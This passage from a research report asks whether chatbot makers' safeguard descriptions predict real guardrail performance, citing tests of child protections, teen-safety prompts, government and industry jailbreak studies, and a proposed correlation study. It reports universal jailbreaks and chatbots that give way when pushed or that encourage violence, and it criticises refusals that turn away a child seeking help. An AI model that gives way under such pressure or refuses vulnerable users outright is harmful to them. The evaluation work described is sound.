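| Romantic companionship | 98.0% |
| Academic dishonesty | About two thirds |
| Hacking and invasion of privacy | 7.4% |

A chatbot is counted as failing if any of its five answers breaks the policy, so even one that usually complies is likely to fail. If each answer from an academic GPT had an independent 20% chance of breaking the policy, 67% of academic GPTs would fail. Many of the romantic GPTs, by contrast, were openly built for a purpose the policy forbids. The review was at fault for approving them, since their names alone should have ruled them out.

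Rodriguez and colleagues also tested the underlying models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and concluded that most violations came from them, though customisation tended to make compliance worse. This may explain the gap between the areas. OpenAI probably trained the models to refuse hacking requests, but had less reason to train them to refuse an affectionate chat or help with an essay. The policy predicted behaviour well where a guardrail enforced it, but poorly where enforcement depended on the review.

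A model's own description of what it refuses may not predict its behaviour. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) compared four models' stated rules with their behaviour and found that the two matched between 25% and 80% of the time. Llama 3.3's stated rules were to refuse every request in 36 of 45 categories of harm, but the model refused only 56% of a standard set of harmful prompts. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score, but that score excludes 13 categories in which the model gave no rule clear enough to test.

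The models that claimed absolute refusal more often tended to follow their rules less. But with only four models, a pattern that strong would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

### Protections for minors

The policies of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity bar children under 13, although Google makes an exception for accounts that a parent supervises. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested what happens when a child uses them anyway. Between December 2025 and January 2026, it ran 720 sessions in which an automated user wrote like a child of 5, 7, 9 or 11. Some messages stated the user's age, while others only hinted at it, for instance by mentioning Peppa Pig.

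When the user gave an age, the chatbots could nearly always repeat it or place the user in the right age group. None ended a session or blocked the user. In two of the 720 sessions, a chatbot suggested having a trusted adult around, but it did not suggest asking a parent for permission to use the service.

The paper calls this a direct contradiction of the companies' policies. The companies might answer that their policies set a rule for users and don't commit the companies to detecting children from what they type. OpenAI's policy, for example, said that it does not "knowingly" collect personal data from children under 13. The paper asks lawmakers to clarify whether a company legally knows something that a user has told its chatbot. The sessions didn't involve user accounts, so they couldn't test guardrails that depend on account history, such as ChatGPT's age prediction.

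Blocking these users would not have been hard. The researchers instructed Gemini 3 to estimate the user's age and end the chat if it was confident that the user was under 13. It ended the chat in 59 of 60 sessions in which the child's age was explicit, but in only 6 of 72 sessions with a single hint. A parent who read "not for children under 13" would probably have assumed that a check like this was already in place.

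#### When a guardrail only partly works

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested one guardrail, a system prompt that gives the model the teenager's age and tells it to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. Twelve clinicians helped design the scenarios and the 22 criteria for a safe answer. An AI model played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbot models, with and without the prompt, and another AI model marked the results.

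| Failures | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

A developer that used this prompt could truthfully write, "We tell the model when it is talking to a teenager, and this cuts safety failures by more than 40%." But that is the overall reduction, and a parent worried about self-harm would be misled, because the prompt made almost no difference on that risk.

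Behaviour also changed during a conversation. Without the prompt, failures on diagnosis, medication and drug misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal. A developer that tested only single messages would have missed this increase.

Mock and colleagues tested the models through the interfaces that developers use rather than the consumer apps, so the failure rates they report don't reflect any guardrails the apps add. Common Sense Media's testing is closer to what a teenager would experience. Torney (2025) told a US Senate committee that the group tests leading platforms with accounts set up to look like teenagers'. Pluribus News' *Safety group to legislators ban companion chatbots for kids* reports that the group assessed three companion apps and found it easy to get round their protections for children. The group's *AI Companions Decoded*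 rates such apps "Unacceptable" for minors and calls for age checks that don't rely on the user's word. That rating is useful to parents, but it doesn't provide a miss rate to compare with a developer's claim.

Tests across many products suggest that general promises are a poor way to tell the products apart. In *Chatbots encouraged ‘teens’ to plan shootings in study*, Hart reports on a test of ten major chatbots with simulated teenagers who planned violence. AI companies had repeatedly promised to protect younger users, but only Anthropic's Claude reliably shut the plans down. Reuters found a similar gap between Grok and its rivals.

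Some of these tests may measure the wrong thing. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026) reports interviews with 19 social workers, therapists and other people who work with vulnerable young people. It criticises existing tests for assuming, without evidence, that certain answers, such as refusals, are appropriate. If a fourteen-year-old tells the homework chatbot that she has been cutting herself and it replies that it can't discuss this, a test that treats refusal as appropriate would count the reply as a success. A developer could report a 99% success rate on such a test even if its chatbot turned away nearly every child who asked for help.

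### Government tests of frontier safeguards

AISI, the British government's testing body, attacks the safeguards of leading AI systems in cooperation with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known weakness to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system in 10 minutes. The second required more than 7 hours and a new technique.

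AISI credits this kind of progress to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers and a form of safety training at OpenAI, and to fixing jailbreaks faster. Both companies have described these measures publicly, so this is some evidence that stronger described safeguards take more effort to defeat. The evidence is limited because AISI doesn't name the two systems or compare their makers' descriptions of them, and the times come from one attack on each.

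AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The forbidden answers these jailbreaks extract are almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. It is therefore much more credible to claim that a safeguard slows attackers down than that it stops them.

Progress has also been uneven. Some recent systems were vulnerable to basic, publicly available jailbreaks, and some answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences and where it chooses to use them. A model's general ability was a weak predictor of how well it resisted attack. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The ability scores in a system card are therefore a poor guide to the guardrails. Details of effort,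 such as the hours of red teaming or how quickly the company fixes a jailbreak, may be a better guide, though nobody seems to have tested that.

Outside government, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used the same tests on four leading models to estimate the cost of jailbreaking them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every jailbreak attempt, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

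Anthropic and OpenAI publish long accounts of their safeguards, while Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro only summarises its own. This is weak evidence that better descriptions go with better guardrails. If the two were unrelated, and a reader had picked Anthropic and OpenAI in advance as the best at describing their safeguards, those companies would take the top two places for guardrails one time in six by chance.

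### A study of the link

No published study appears to have measured whether products with better guardrail descriptions have better guardrails. The Foundation Model Transparency Index and similar scores measure disclosure, and leaderboards measure performance, but nobody seems to have compared the two across enough products to tell. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sets them side by side for a few models but deliberately draws no conclusion. Because 13 of its 70 basic values are estimates and its figures came from different tests, it recommends reporting ability, robustness and disclosure separately.

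*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study, though it covers a simpler kind of AI. It examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people checked each model card for 39 pieces of information, and the researchers ran the models on seven sets of test examples. Models with fuller cards did slightly better on six of the sets, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.23. The correlation was close to zero on the other set. Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

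The cards predicted popularity much better, with a correlation of 0.62 between full information and downloads. Either people prefer well-documented models, or developers write better cards once a model becomes popular.

Kadasi and colleagues also report that about 88% of developers who published a score overstated their model's performance. The researchers usually didn't know which data a developer had used, so they tested the models on other, similar data. Most models do worse on unfamiliar text, so the published scores may well have been correct for the original tests but a poor guide to performance on other data.

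Content filters are often classifiers too, so a similarly weak link is a reasonable first guess for guardrails. The guess is tentative because nobody was attacking these models and their developers had little to lose from a bad card.

#### How to run it

A direct test could work like this:

1. Choose chatbots that differ in size, price and purpose, including obscure ones. Save each public description and test the product in the same week, so that neither can change in between.
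2. Remove the names and have two people score each description without knowing whose it is. They could score each element of a testable description, such as the decision rule, on the same scale as STREAM.
3. Have a separate team, which hasn't seen the descriptions, send every product the same harmful and harmless requests through the ordinary app. It should record both the miss rate and the false alarm rate, and average them so that a chatbot can't win by refusing everything.
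4. Rank the products by description and by performance, and calculate the correlation. The researchers should publish this plan before they start, so that they can't choose the most flattering analysis afterwards.

The scorers should give points for reporting a miss rate, but not extra points for a low one. Otherwise the study would partly measure whether the claims are true, which should be tested separately by comparing each claimed rate with the measured one.

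Existing scoring schemes could save some work. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) divides AI documentation into 23 subsections and uses AI models to score how complete each one is. A quarter of the marks are for safety evaluation, but the scheme would need extra items for guardrails.

#### How many products it would need

A small study could easily miss a real link. *IatroBench* (2026) used only five models to test for a link between safety training and one kind of failure in medical answers. With so few models, a correlation would have had to exceed 0.9 to be statistically significant.

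For the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a link that exists), the number of products needed to detect a correlation *r* is roughly

*n* = (2.8 / artanh *r*)² + 3

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a standard function on scientific calculators. The table gives the result for three correlations. Its middle column shows how often, if you picked two products at random, the one with the better description would also have the better guardrail. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

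| Correlation | Better description goes with better guardrail | Products needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% of the time | About 30 |
| 0.3 | 60% | About 85 |
| 0.2 | 56% | About 195 |

If guardrails resemble the models on Hugging Face, even 85 products would probably be too few to detect a link between description and behaviour. But a correlation of 0.2 would hardly help a parent choose between two chatbots, so a study of 85 products could still rule out a link strong enough to be useful.

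Imprecise scoring would increase the number of products the study needs. If noise made up a fifth of the variation in each of the description scores and the test results, a true correlation of 0.5 would look like 0.4, and the study would need about 47 products instead of 30. The researchers should also limit how many products they include from each underlying model, because 85 chatbots built on the same five models would provide much less information than 85 unrelated ones.

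An easier first version of the study could use existing test results, so researchers would only have to score the descriptions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attack breaks the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models. For chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also takes account of whether models answer harmless requests. With 54 models, the study could detect a correlation of about 0.37 or stronger. However, many of the models come from the same few companies, and the results may not apply to apps built on them.

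A strong correlation would be useful to parents, but it wouldn't show a government that requiring better descriptions makes products safer. Careful companies might write better descriptions and also build safer products. To find out, researchers could recruit 200 small developers, give a random half of them a detailed template and help filling it in, and test all 200 chatbots six months later. If the chatbots from the half with the template had improved more, the difference would be due to writing the descriptions.
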